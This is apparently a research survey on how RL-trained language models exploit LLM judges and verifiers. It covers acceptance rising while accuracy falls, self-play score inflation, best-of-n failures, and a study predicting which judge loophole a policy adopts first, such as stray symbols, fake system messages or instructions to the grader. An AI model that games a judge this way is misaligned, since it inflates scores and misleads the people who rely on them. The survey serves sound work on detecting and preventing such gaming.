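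### Experts' ratings of a rubric-trained policy

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had people rate a trained policy. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Each rubric came from a published paper, and the judge credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including efficiency in cost and effort. They penalized plans over 750 words, so the policy could not rely on the easiest way to collect points, which was to write longer plans.

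Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and starting models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of ratings, plus or minus about 5 points. They also judged it better at meeting the stated requirements (77%) and more thorough (73%), but it won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

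Scores from a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had shown the same weakness during training. It scored the plans against the same rubrics and guidelines as the training judge, but its scores for cost and effort efficiency fell while the training judge's rose. Sharing the criteria did not hide the decline here because they included efficiency. The models were less reliable on individual plans, where the majority verdict of three frontier models had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus.

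Claude's overall score began to diverge from the training judge's around step 120, so the team chose the checkpoint from step 100. The experts saw a policy from just before the suspected onset of overoptimization. Their ratings show that rubric training can produce plans that people prefer, but not whether that preference would have held for plans from later checkpoints. This single comparison took 225 hours of expert time.

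## Judges without an answer key on problems with known answers

Expert ratings like those Goel and colleagues collected take too long to repeat at every checkpoint. When the task is arithmetic, a program can check every answer the policy writes at every step. Several researchers have therefore optimized policies against a reference-free judge, which is given a question and an answer but no solution, and used the answer key as the gold standard.

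### What an answer key can stand in for

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports the largest set of such runs, 42 in total, each of which produced at least 9,600 answers. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents per human judgment, human labels for all the answers would have cost more than $120,000. The whole study took about 67 hours on A100 processors. Exact labels also make false positives easy to define, since nobody has to decide whether a low score reflects a bad answer or a strict rater.

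With an answer key, two correct solutions get the same label even if one is much clearer, and a sound method with one slip counts as a complete failure. People also don't always agree with the key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that their evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

The judge's task is also narrower than grading an essay, because it only has to decide whether an answer is correct. It mostly errs by missing mistakes in the answer, and a bias toward flattery or long lists matters less. These experiments can therefore measure how fast a policy learns to exploit a judge's errors, but not how much readers of ordinary prose would mind the result.

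### Acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Both had first learned from 2,000 worked solutions, and they started at 33% and 61% correct on 200 held-out problems. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps. The eight judges were off-the-shelf models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and frozen weights. Each judge was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct, and answered yes or no without reasoning first. The reward was a rescaled probability of "yes", so ties were rare.

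With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across the 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value, and the standard error of one measurement is about 3.4 points. Accuracy did not show the initial rise of the textbook overoptimization curve.

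The accepted errors resemble ordinary student mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy works out all three numbers correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepts the answer. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In nearly all pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them.

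These accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Accuracy on the randomly sampled training answers did rise and then fall in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the smaller policy, it rose from about 22% to between 29% and 47%. Wang attributes most of this rise to sharpening, in which random samples converge on the answer the model was already most likely to give. At step 50, the larger policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge had gained 23 points under random sampling but had no detectable gain under greedy decoding. Someone who samples from the model would still get more correct answers, so whether accuracy initially rises depends partly on the decoding method.

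#### The control with correct rewards

Flat accuracy might also mean that the policies had nothing more to learn from this recipe. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller one gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges.

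Even for the larger policy, the contrast is clear only with some judges. On the 200-problem test, it finished at 65% with the answer key, 61% with the 7-billion-parameter judge, and 43% or 44% with the two worst judges. The 4-point gap is small enough to be noise, unlike the gaps of more than 20 points.

A stronger judge can produce real gains. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on competition mathematics, using a judge about 16 times its size that their company had built and that did not see the answer key. After 100 steps, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and about 72.9% for random rewards. The judge's scores were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be correct. Calibration may not have mattered much, since an ordinary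 judge built on the same model reached 75.5%, and the researchers treat differences of one or two points as unresolved.

That run lasted longer than it took Wang's policies to start exploiting their best judge, so its length doesn't explain the difference. The judge is a likelier reason, since it was more than three times the size of Wang's largest. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. A policy trained only on those problems reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, but the difference was not significant.

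### The fooled fraction and the onset

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training, so raw false-positive rates are hard to compare. Wang measures the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge then accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% later, which gives h of about 0.81.

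Onset is the first step at which h reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang uses thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, which correspond to false-positive rates of 49% and 63% for the pairing just described.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Onset at h = 0.3 (step) | Average h, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
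| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 49 | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 14 | 0.98 |
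| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 66% to 78% | 61% | 45 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 69% to 90% | 59% | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | Not logged | 47% | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 65% to 93% | 44% | 34 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% to 99% | 43% | 17 | 0.97 |

The onsets at h = 0.3 range from 13 to 49 steps. At h = 0.5 they range from 19 to about 190 steps, but the upper figure is an extrapolation because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before the judge was fooled that often.

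In 33 of the 42 runs, onset came before the sampled training answers reached their highest accuracy, so it doesn't mark the best place to stop. A policy can become more accurate and better at convincing the judge at the same time, as long as its remaining errors are the convincing ones.

The program that reads the final answers also makes mistakes. Wang checked 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, from pairings where the answer format had changed, and found that 17 were right. Twelve of these came from the larger policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge. They were usually marked wrong because another number, such as the "2" in "2 hours", followed the real answer. Correcting for such errors lowers that pairing's h from 0.41 to 0.37.

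### Does the judge set the pace, or the gap?

One account of judge exploitation holds that the gap in ability between judge and policy sets its pace. A judge far ahead of the policy should then last longer. The alternative is that the judge's own quality matters, whichever policy it faces. Wang measures the gap before training as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

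Wang chose two comparisons in advance to tell these accounts apart. In one, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge has a gap of 1.49. If the gap determined when onset occurs, onset in the first pairing should come later or at the same time. Instead, it came 2.6 times sooner at h = 0.3. It also came at a smaller KL divergence, 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer compared with 13.5 to 15.8, although only two of the four runs in the second pairing have this measurement. In the other comparison, onset also came sooner in the pairing with the larger gap, by a factor of 1.6.

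Two comparisons are little to go on, and the correlations across all 12 pairings are less decisive:

| Correlated with | Onset at h = 0.3 (95% interval) | Average h, steps 101–150 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) |
| Gap | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |

Only the correlation between the judge's AUC and how deeply it was fooled has an interval that excludes zero. The data don't clearly show that AUC predicts either outcome better than the gap does. This is hard to settle because, for a given policy, the gap is the logit of AUC minus a constant, so the two measures can disagree only in comparisons between policies, and there are only two policies. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

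AUC leaves much unexplained. The Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters and the Llama judge with 3 billion had nearly the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, yet onset came at step 18 for one and step 34 for the other. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters the average h ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. AUC also does not measure how often the starting policy already makes the mistakes a judge accepts, which could matter more for timing.

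These results cover only policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, one dataset, and non-reasoning judges. They don't test the case that worries people most, a judge clearly weaker than the policy it grades, because the only judge smaller than its policy solved about as many problems as the policy did.

### Self-play and the limit set by accuracy

The judge can also be the policy itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou had Qwen3 models write four answers to each GSM8K training question, judge their own answers, and train with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. The models had to reply in a format that suppressed their reasoning, to keep accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%.

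The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. Let a be the policy's accuracy and FNR the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers the judge rejects. The judge passes a(1 − FNR) correct answers and (1 − a)FPR wrong ones. Subtracting a leaves

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

Before training, a was 0.209, FPR was 0.651 and FNR was 0.036. The formula gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209. After training, the run with the least inflation had an FPR of 0.906 and an FNR of 0.035, for which the formula gives a gap of 0.716. The measured gap averaged 0.735 over three runs.

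The gap can't exceed 1 − a, which it reaches when the judge accepts everything. A policy that is usually right therefore leaves little room for inflation:

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Limit on the gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
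| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

This bound is true by definition when it uses current accuracy, since no pass rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The table uses starting accuracy instead, which makes the bound a testable prediction that holds only if training doesn't make the policy worse. Wang's smaller policy violates it with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Acceptance reached about 100% while accuracy fell to 2%, a gap of 0.98, when starting accuracy would have allowed at most 0.67.

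Self-play didn't always inflate the scores. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. A developer who ran it only once could have concluded that the judge was safe.

### Why a panel of judges accepts the same errors

Zhou had other judges grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers from before and after self-play. None of them had supplied the reward:

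| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the solution rates how plausible an answer looks, and that judges from different families largely agree on this. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, every judge accepts more of them. Requiring unanimity doesn't filter out wrong answers that look plausible to all the judges.

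The figures support this only in part. If the three judges' verdicts on wrong answers were independent, all three would accept about 47% of them (0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57). The observed 55% shows some overlap, but most of that 55% is explained by each judge's own leniency. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Llama's acceptance rate rose by 9 points while the rate for the policy's own judge rose by 26, which suggests that many of the new errors didn't transfer to Llama.

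Rewarding the policy only when all three judges accepted an answer made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

Wang found less transfer. Errors that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while errors that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. Perhaps a very lenient judge rewards even unconvincing errors, so a policy learns to make errors that other models also miss only when it is trained against a stricter judge.

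Judges share false rejections as well. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), most of the other judges also rejected 61% to 88% of the correct answers that a given judge rejected, compared with 16% to 36% of those it accepted. Like the judges of open-ended text that Hossain and colleagues tested, these models provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges would.

### Having the judge answer first

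Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before grading lowered its false-positive rate in Zhou's study only from about 89% to 71.9%. When the judge instead had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only a match, the rate fell to 1.2%, a single mistake in a sample with about 90 wrong answers. The judge could see the policy's answer from the start in both versions.

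The explanation is that a judge reading a plausible solution tends to follow its steps and arrive at the same result. A judge that has worked out its own answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is then at most

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy on those problems).

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it had worked independently, it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate would be lower, because two solvers who both go wrong often get different numbers. The observed 71.9% is about ten times the limit, so the judge that was merely told to solve the problem can't have done so independently.

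The test favors the method, because the judge and policy were the same model and only the policy had its reasoning suppressed. The judge was right 93% of the time and the policy 20%. A developer with such a judge already has something close to an answer key. Zhou used a version of this judge as the reward, having it solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

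Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried the method where the judge was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a short Python task, the two best-scoring ones seeded the next batch, and the cycle ran for 12 rounds. Half of the score came from tests that the search could see and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. Tests that the search never saw served as the gold standard. The table counts the solutions, out of 96 in each run, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests:

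| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90, 93 | 0, 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37, 41 | 50, 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge quoted the faulty line, described what it did and gave the solution full marks. On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. In one run, the search converged on solutions that passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution did.

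When asked directly, Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts and the duration task in none, so the perfect result on intervals may be partly due to luck in which solution the judge wrote. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. When it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Having a model attempt the task a few times costs pennies and seems a better guide to how well it will judge than its price or general reputation.

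Few developers make the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the one it is grading. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations in popular evaluation software and found none that did this. Nine told the judge to reason step by step with the answer in view, which barely helped in Zhou's test. The method has no obvious equivalent for essays, which have no single answer to match.

### Choosing the best of several answers

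Selecting among more candidates can exploit a judge even without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then pick one that it judged correct, with unit tests as the gold standard. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

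This is worse than the judge's error rates suggest. In Zhou's separate test of single programs, the judge accepted 88% of working programs and 45% of broken ones, so about 46% of the programs it accepted worked. But best-of-n has to choose among candidates for the same problem. If the model can't solve that problem, more candidates only make the judge more likely to accept a broken program.

Having the judge write its own solution first narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

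In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge score four answers to each of 5,000 ordinary chatbot prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the gold scores overall, but only 0.27 once each prompt's average was subtracted. The judge was fairly good at recognizing which prompts had produced poor answers, but weaker at telling which of the four answers to a prompt was best. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

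A simple model predicts something close to this. Suppose that gold scores O and judge scores S for one prompt are standard normal, with correlation ρ. The expected gold score of an answer the judge scores S is ρS, so choosing the highest of n judge scores gives an expected gold score of

ρ × E[max S] = ρ × E[max O].

A perfect judge would get E[max O], so the judge captures a share ρ of the possible gain for any n, which would be 27% with ρ = 0.27. Ties probably explain much of the shortfall, since the judge gave identical scores in two thirds of the pairs.

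The source of this study's gold scores is uncertain. Landesberg takes the scores stored with the dataset as given. Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which appears to use the same data, took its quality scores from GPT-5, so the gold scores probably come from a model and not human raters. But the 2026 paper also names GPT-5 as the judge under test, and that judge's correlation with the gold scores was only 0.47. A model should agree with itself more than that, and the newer GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 against the same scores. Either the gold scores come from somewhere else or the paper misidentifies the judge.

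A test on 512 mathematics problems, with correct answers as gold, also supports the conclusion. A judge captured 30% of the possible gain. Asking a judge to compare answers directly helped when there were two, raising the share captured from 21% to 61% on one set of pairs. With four answers, both judges tested did worse when they compared every pair than when they scored each answer separately.

On problems with a single correct answer, a judge also has to beat majority vote, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found that an unrestricted judge choosing from fixed sets of candidates gave roughly no improvement over majority vote.

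## Predicting which judge error is exploited first, and when

Wang could use the fooled fraction to identify when exploitation began, but only after training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first, and at what step. The gold standard was an answer checker hidden from the policy. Unlike Wang's judges, theirs are given the correct answer and only have to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Many of these judges still accept responses that contain no answer, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be correct.

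### Exposure

A judge's error affects training only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

Exposure is the number of rewarded faulty responses to expect per step at the start of training, and it equals N × p × FPR. N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show a given faulty pattern, and FPR is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy produces once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of only 0.026.

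Measuring both rates takes little compute. The team submitted every pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 problems, and sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems.

### Planting the patterns

The study covers 14 types of pattern, including gibberish, fake system messages, instructions to the grader, false claims of a proof, and opening phrases with no solution after them. Thirteen come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025), and the last comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

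Only 19 of the 174,760 responses sampled from the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fit any of the 14 types. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) had already found in *Countdown-Code* that 1% of exploiting examples in fine-tuning data is enough for the behavior to resurface in reinforcement learning.

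Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. These percentages rotated across three random seeds, so each pattern had each percentage once. The judge's acceptance rate for each pattern stayed the same, which separates the effect of how often a pattern is produced from the effect of how often the judge accepts it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Four judges rewarded policies on hard and easy mathematics problems, and the other three on hard problems only. Three control runs started from a policy without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty. Every ten steps, the team examined 200 outputs on separate problems. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of outputs that showed it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points for two evaluations in a row.

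### The first pattern exploited

Exploitation began in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems, and in none of the 12 on easy problems. In every run where it began, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of its acceptance rate and production rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, the highest production rate in two, and neither in five.

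These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Acceptance rate alone also does well at a different task, separating the patterns the policy will exploit from those it won't, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.974 for exposure. Using the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers as the predictor gives an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than chance.

A further six runs pitted the two rates against each other. Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs in which exposure favored one pattern while acceptance or production alone favored the other. They recorded their predictions before training. One run from each pair went as follows:

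| Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| False claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | – | None |
| | | | | | |
| Stray symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Opening phrase only | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | – | 50 |
| | | | | | |
| False claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
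| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | – | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs, and each onset fell within its predicted window. But every onset came earlier than the central prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

### Estimating the onset step

The patterns exploited in the main runs had each appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset. A pattern with an exposure of 3.1 would reach those totals after 75 and 257 steps if it kept being rewarded at its starting rate. Reinforcement shortens this time because each reward makes the pattern more common, so the next reward comes sooner. Averaged over the period before onset, the first patterns exploited in the main runs were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. At twice the starting rate, the pattern with an exposure of 3.1 would reach the same totals after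 37 and 129 steps.

Across the 12 runs, the onset step t was close to inversely proportional to the exposure x. The fitted line is

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x,

which puts onset at about step 87 for an exposure of 3.1. The 90% window extends from roughly half to twice the predicted step. That is precise enough to decide how often to inspect outputs, but not to choose a stopping point. The fit also includes only patterns that took off within 300 steps, so it probably understates the wait at low exposures.

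### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

In a GRPO group of eight responses where the judge accepts a fraction q, accepted responses score 1 and the average is q. Dividing the difference, 1 − q, by the group's standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), gives an accepted response an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts six, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.54. An accepted exploit on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so the policy learns far more from it than from one on an easy problem. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

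A factor of 2.6 seems too small to explain why no exploitation occurred on easy problems. Some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4, for which the fitted line predicts onset near step 28. A push 2.6 times weaker should only have delayed their exploitation.

Rejected copies of a pattern probably explain much of the rest. They receive a negative advantage, so the average over all copies is proportional to

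(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The average advantage of a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is about 0.98 when q is 21% and −0.06 when q is 64%, so training on easy problems would slightly discourage it. A pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still be encouraged, but its advantage would shrink as the policy's ordinary answers improved. Multiplying the average advantage by the production rate raises the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it ranks the patterns on easy problems lower.

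The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

### Takeovers and patches

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which pattern is exploited first, but not which is exploited last. Once most responses in a group contain the first pattern, the group's average acceptance approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and the pattern's advantage falls toward zero. Any pattern the judge accepts more often then has a positive advantage, provided the policy still produces it. In the table's second pair, the judge accepted the stray symbol 69% of the time and the opening phrase 86%. Use of the opening phrase began rising sharply ten steps after use of the symbol did, and the phrase had replaced the symbol by step 300.

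Six runs had a later onset of this kind, and in each the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate. In the first pair, the false claim of a proof also had a higher acceptance rate than the claim of authority, but the policy had stopped producing it and so kept making the claim of authority.

Patching one error delays exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original winner, another pattern rose sharply only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate did so in none.

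### Policies without planted patterns

Policies without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps, either in the three control runs, which used the most vulnerable judge, or in another run where only 5 of 76,800 responses fit any of the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted every such response, natural exposure would have been below 0.03, or fewer than ten rewards in a whole run. The experiment therefore shows which of several available exploits a policy adopts, not how often policies discover them on their own.

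*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a training run in which the policy collapsed into producing short opening phrases, which a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a rule-based checker and used a small model to review the answers that the checker rejected. The policy exploited the small model after they fine-tuned it for checking answers, but did not exploit the original, even though the fine-tuned version was more accurate on a fixed test. They used GPT-4o as the gold standard for the training rewards.

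Acceptance rates help explain that result. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted one of the patterns 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original judge, and another 61% of the time, compared with 37%. When training on hard problems began from identical policies, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

Exposure may also explain why Wang's policies began exploiting their judges within 50 steps, even though no errors were planted. From the first step, the policies produced ordinary wrong answers that the judges accepted.

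### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Habits such as self-praise or a warm tone are harder to define than a stray symbol. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes them measurable by building the bias into the judge instead of the policy. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second checks for a chosen habit. The reward is the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the habit is present. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B.

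The gold standard here is a judge's rubric score without the bonus. Two of the researchers also scored a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Onset is the first step at which both the average bonus and the habit's share of top-scoring answers pass set thresholds. The team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. It also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the habit was more common in answers that did well on the rubric:

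| Task | Favored habit | Odds ratio | Onset (range across thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
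| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

When training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the habits that tend to accompany them. Self-praise tended to accompany worse answers and took hold late. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but this is based on only six runs.

The policy never exploited the bias in two other runs, one rewarding warm closings in instruction following and the other rewarding the three-part format in health answers. The researchers attribute both results to how rare the habits were in those tasks. How often the policy produces a habit is the production half of exposure. The odds ratio doesn't measure it, because a rare habit can still be associated with good answers.

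A larger bonus made onset earlier, but less than proportionally. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in health answers, and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part format.

### Measuring the true reward of every response

Most experiments apply their gold standard only to occasional checkpoints. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calculated the true reward of every training response. The 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find the exact reasons and score each explanation for missing or irrelevant features.

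The team then trained policies on seven kinds of flawed verifier for 150 steps while logging the true reward. One verifier checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra, irrelevant ones. Its score reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. Policies trained on the true reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

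A verifier that checked only whether the policy had stated the right decision failed differently, because nearly every response got full marks almost from the start. The policy therefore had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score drifted to 0.714. Both runs would have looked successful without the true reward.

Before training, the team also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it generally scored too high or too low. Verifiers that ranked explanations badly and scored them too high tended to reduce true reward the most. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and models, the effect had the same direction but a different size. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features lowered true reward by about 0.2 points in the original runs and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ten repeats.

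One verifier used a language-model judge, Claude Haiku, to identify the features an explanation cited. The verifier preferred the worse explanation 9% of the time and scored slightly too low on average. The policy trained with it finished at 0.865, about the same as the policy trained with the true reward. This is encouraging, but it comes from one run in which the judge had a narrow task.

### When updates favor exploits over correct answers

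In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a condition under which exploits become more common relative to correct answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the gradient of the acceptance rate exactly.

Let e be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. For correct responses (C), exploits (E) and rejected responses (R), let g be the gradient of the log-probability of that group, which is the direction that makes the group more likely. The exploit share grows if and only if

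(g_E − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + e‖g_E − g_C‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with e, because exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

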